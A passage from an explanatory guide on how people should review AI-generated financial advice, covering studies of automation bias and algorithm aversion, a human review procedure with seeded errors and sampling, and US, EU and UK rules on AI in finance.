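The comfort helped customers here because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans. Yang and colleagues estimate that customers' payoffs were 45% higher when they knew a banker was involved. That estimate is based on logarithms, which give great weight to loans that return almost nothing, so the average gain in euros was probably much smaller. The researchers also warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI's predictions were unreliable.

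*Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024), a larger Canadian experiment, found weaker effects. The Behavioural Insights Team, working with the Ontario Securities Commission, the province's investment regulator, asked 7,771 people in two waves to divide an imaginary 20,000 dollars between shares, bonds and cash. Most received a suggestion from a person, an AI tool or a person using an AI tool. Some suggestions were sound and others clearly unsuitable, such as 75% in shares for a cautious investor.

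People departed from a suggestion 9% less when it came from a person using AI than when it came from a person alone, and 6% less than when it came from AI alone. Neither difference met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

The soundness of the suggestion seemed to matter much more, since people departed from sound suggestions 74% less than from unsound ones. But in the first wave, people followed the unsound suggestions more closely. Those suggestions put 20% in cash, roughly what people chose without advice. Participants may therefore have been following suggestions that matched what they already wanted, rather than recognising good advice. The Ontario Securities Commission notes that unsound suggestions still had a material effect on people's choices.

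Canadian rules require human oversight of investment advice, whatever technology produces it. If their adviser says that a person has reviewed the tool's recommendation, the couple should ask what that person checked and what changed as a result.

### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an output because a machine produced it. Yang and colleagues describe a study in which recruiters screened job applications less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. Automation bias can therefore get worse as tools improve. Someone who has found no errors in the last hundred results has little reason to read the next one closely, though it may contain an important error.

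The opposite mistake is to abandon a good tool after seeing it fail once. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, and Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tolerate errors from algorithms less than errors from other people. The couple might stop using a tool that gave the wrong date for one crash and go back to their own memory, even though it is less reliable.

How much one error should count against a tool depends on how many answers the reviewers have checked. Suppose they think a tool is equally likely to be good, with errors in 2% of its answers, or poor, with errors in 20%. If the first answer they check is wrong, the chance that the tool is good falls from 50% to 9%. But if they check twenty answers and find one error, the chance rises from 50% to 83%, because a poor tool would usually have made more errors. Reviewers should therefore count every answer they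 check, including the correct ones.

This calculation treats errors as independent, so it doesn't apply when the tool has repeated one mistake for every fund.

### Answering first or looking first

A reviewer can form a view before seeing the AI's answer or start from that answer. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, studied people who answered first. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension between eleven products, then showed each employee either an aggressive or a conservative AI portfolio. 81% then changed their choice. Of those who did, 95% moved towards the AI's portfolio, on average by about half of the suggested change.

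Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two AI portfolios carried through to people's final choices. The advice changed how much risk they took but had no detectable effect on their expected return per unit of risk. Adding a short explanation to the portfolio made no detectable difference.

Answering first therefore doesn't stop the tool from influencing people, and choosing a figure halfway between their own and the tool's can be dangerous. Suppose the couple write down 40% in shares, the limit from their capacity calculation, and a tool then suggests 60%. If they settle on 50% and shares halve, they will have 750,000 dollars, 50,000 below their floor. They should change their figure only if they can name the fact or calculation that changed their minds.

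In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI, either recording a provisional answer before seeing the AI's or seeing the AI's from the start. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion.

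For numerical estimates, answering before seeing the tool's figure also makes it more useful to average the two. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, averaging them cuts the typical error by 29%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because one partner saw the tool's figure before guessing, averaging cuts it by only 5%. The couple could average their estimate of next year's medical bills with the tool's. They shouldn't do so when one figure comes from a formula and the other from a hunch, because the two are not equally accurate.

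A third possibility is for the AI to give advice only when it is likely to help. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) reports a large experiment in which people made better decisions with such a system than with one that always gave advice. The selective system also helped people learn.

The couple should answer first when a question depends on their values or on facts only they know, such as which spending is essential. For a drawdown or tax calculation, they can run the tool first and then check its work.

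### A review procedure

Suppose an advisory firm has an AI tool prepare 200 recommendations a month, and one adviser reviews them.

The adviser should see the client's facts, their sources and the calculation before the tool's recommendation. The adviser writes down the most the client can afford to hold in shares, then opens the recommendation and compares the two. Yang and colleagues did something similar when they showed bankers a model's risk rating but withheld its advice on whether to invest, so that the bankers would have to think.

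The adviser should check every recommendation that could do serious harm, such as a large sale or an allocation within five percentage points of the client's limit, and a random sample of the rest. If a random sample of n recommendations contains no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3 ÷ n. For a sample of 60, that limit is about 5%, so up to seven recommendations in a low-risk group of 140 could still be wrong. The firm has to decide whether it can accept that.

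A colleague can plant known errors, called **seeded errors**, to test whether the adviser is paying attention. They might delete a pension from one file and swap two funds in another, keeping a list so that they can remove every planted error before anything reaches a client. Suppose the colleague plants ten errors, and the adviser finds seven of them along with 14 real ones. If the planted errors were as hard to find as the real ones, the adviser caught about 70% of the real errors too. That means the files had about 20 real errors (14 ÷ 0.7), and about six are still there.

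One of the couple could plant three errors in their own spreadsheet for the other to find. Finding all three would be weak reassurance, because someone who misses 30% of errors would still find all three about a third of the time.

The adviser must be able to halt a trade without first persuading the person who will earn money from it. If an AI agent places the trades, the adviser also needs a way to cut off its access immediately. The couple can agree that either of them may delay any sale for a week without giving a reason, unless they need the money for bills.

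Each time the adviser disagrees with the tool, they record both figures, the reason for any change, and later which figure was right, if anyone can tell. After a few hundred cases, this record and the seeded errors will give rough values for c and f in the formula above. If the adviser spoils more answers than they correct on some kind of task, they should only flag doubtful cases there. The seeded errors will also show whether an adviser who approves 200 recommendations in a row did so because the recommendations were sound or because they stopped reading them.

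### What regulators expect of firms

In April 2026, three US bank regulators issued joint guidance, known at the Federal Reserve as SR 26-2, on the risks of banks' use of quantitative models. It replaced guidance from 2011 and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with enough expertise to find problems, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. The reviewer in the procedure above needs the same three qualities. For example, a junior employee who finds an error but can't delay a trade doesn't have enough standing.

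When a model stops performing as expected, a bank can add an overlay, adjust the model or rebuild it. The guidance also covers models that banks buy from other companies, so a bank that can't see a supplier's code still has to test whether the model works.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but according to a footnote, banks should use their own risk management to decide what controls those tools need. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. If a bank uses an LLM to write a conventional model, the finished model would seem to fall under the guidance even though the LLM doesn't.

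The EU has gone further by making oversight a legal duty for some uses. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, apart from those that detect fraud. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also states that they should remain aware of automation bias. But the duty doesn't yet apply to credit scoring, because an amendment postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

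Staff who can reverse a score won't necessarily do so when it is wrong. A lender could give its staff every power in Article 14 and still have them approve 300 scores an hour. The Act's list of high-risk uses also leaves out ordinary investment advice, so the suitability rules that bind investment firms are the couple's main protection there.

Britain has so far applied its existing financial rules to AI. Under the Senior Managers Regime, named executives are personally accountable for their part of a firm, so they can't escape responsibility by saying that the AI made the decision. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* expects both to stay unchanged, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. Freshfields reports that the Mills review called the current framework a strong foundation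 but expects it to come under more pressure as AI systems start to act for firms and customers.

These rules don't normally apply to companies that offer general-purpose chatbots. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), Mills did not recommend extending regulation to such chatbots now, but asked the FCA to review their impact within three to six months, or by early January 2027. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* lists the FCA's options after that review: amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the boundary of regulation, or leave things as they are.

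### What the couple can do if the advice was bad

Their options depend on who gave the advice. In Britain, the position is roughly as follows.

| Source of the advice | Who answers for it | What the couple can do |
|---|---|---|
| A regulated adviser who used an AI tool | The adviser's firm | Complain to the firm, then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation |
| A regulated firm's own AI adviser | The firm | The same |
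| A general-purpose chatbot | In practice, usually the couple | Complain to the company, or sue it |
| Their own agent, trading through a broker | Often unclear | Ask the broker and the agent's supplier in writing before connecting it |

Suing a chatbot company would be slow and uncertain. The couple would probably have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that the answer breached it and that the answer caused their loss. The company could reply that it had told them in its terms not to rely on the output as professional advice. The couple should save the whole conversation, with the date and model name, because they may not get the same answer again. A broker that only carries out their orders isn't normally responsible for whether the trades suit them.

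In the FCA's August 2026 survey of investors aged 18 to 40, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI is regulated, and 38% were willing to decide on the AI's output alone. Anyone in both groups would be taking the whole risk while believing they had some protection.

### Whether to regulate general-purpose chatbots

One argument for regulation is that an adviser and a chatbot can both tell a couple to put 60% in shares, but only the adviser's firm has to justify the figure. Users are also poor at telling good advice from bad and may not discover an error for decades, so they can't be expected to drive bad advisers out of the market. A flaw in a popular model can affect millions of people at once. Regulated firms also complain that they bear costs their new competitors don't. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* describes this as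 a tension between regulated firms and AI platforms outside the rules.

Opponents can point out that many chatbot users would otherwise get no advice at all. In the simulations by Choukhmane and colleagues, following a chatbot led most people to save more and own diversified funds. Chatbot companies might refuse to answer personal questions about money if they had to meet the full suitability rules, which would most hurt people who can't afford an adviser. Regulation also doesn't guarantee good advice, as members of the British Steel pension scheme found out. It did, however, give them a route to compensation.

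Regulated firms could use AI to offer cheaper advice. *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (Investment Week, 2026) reports that leaders of advice businesses welcomed the parts of the Mills review that discuss this. According to the FCA, the review also recommends a public-interest AI service to help people manage money. If either the firms' advice or the public service were cheap and good enough, restricting general-purpose chatbots would do less harm.

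The disagreement therefore depends largely on what people would do without the chatbot. A 25-year-old with savings in a current account may gain from imperfect advice, while the couple could pay for a planner and have much more to lose. Rules based on what a tool does could treat the two cases differently. A chatbot that explains what a bond is might need no new rules, one that suggests an allocation might have to carry a notice that the user has no right to compensation, and an agent that sells a retiree's shares might have to meet standards close to an adviser's. The notice would correct the false belief of the 44% at little cost, but users who lost money still wouldn't be compensated.
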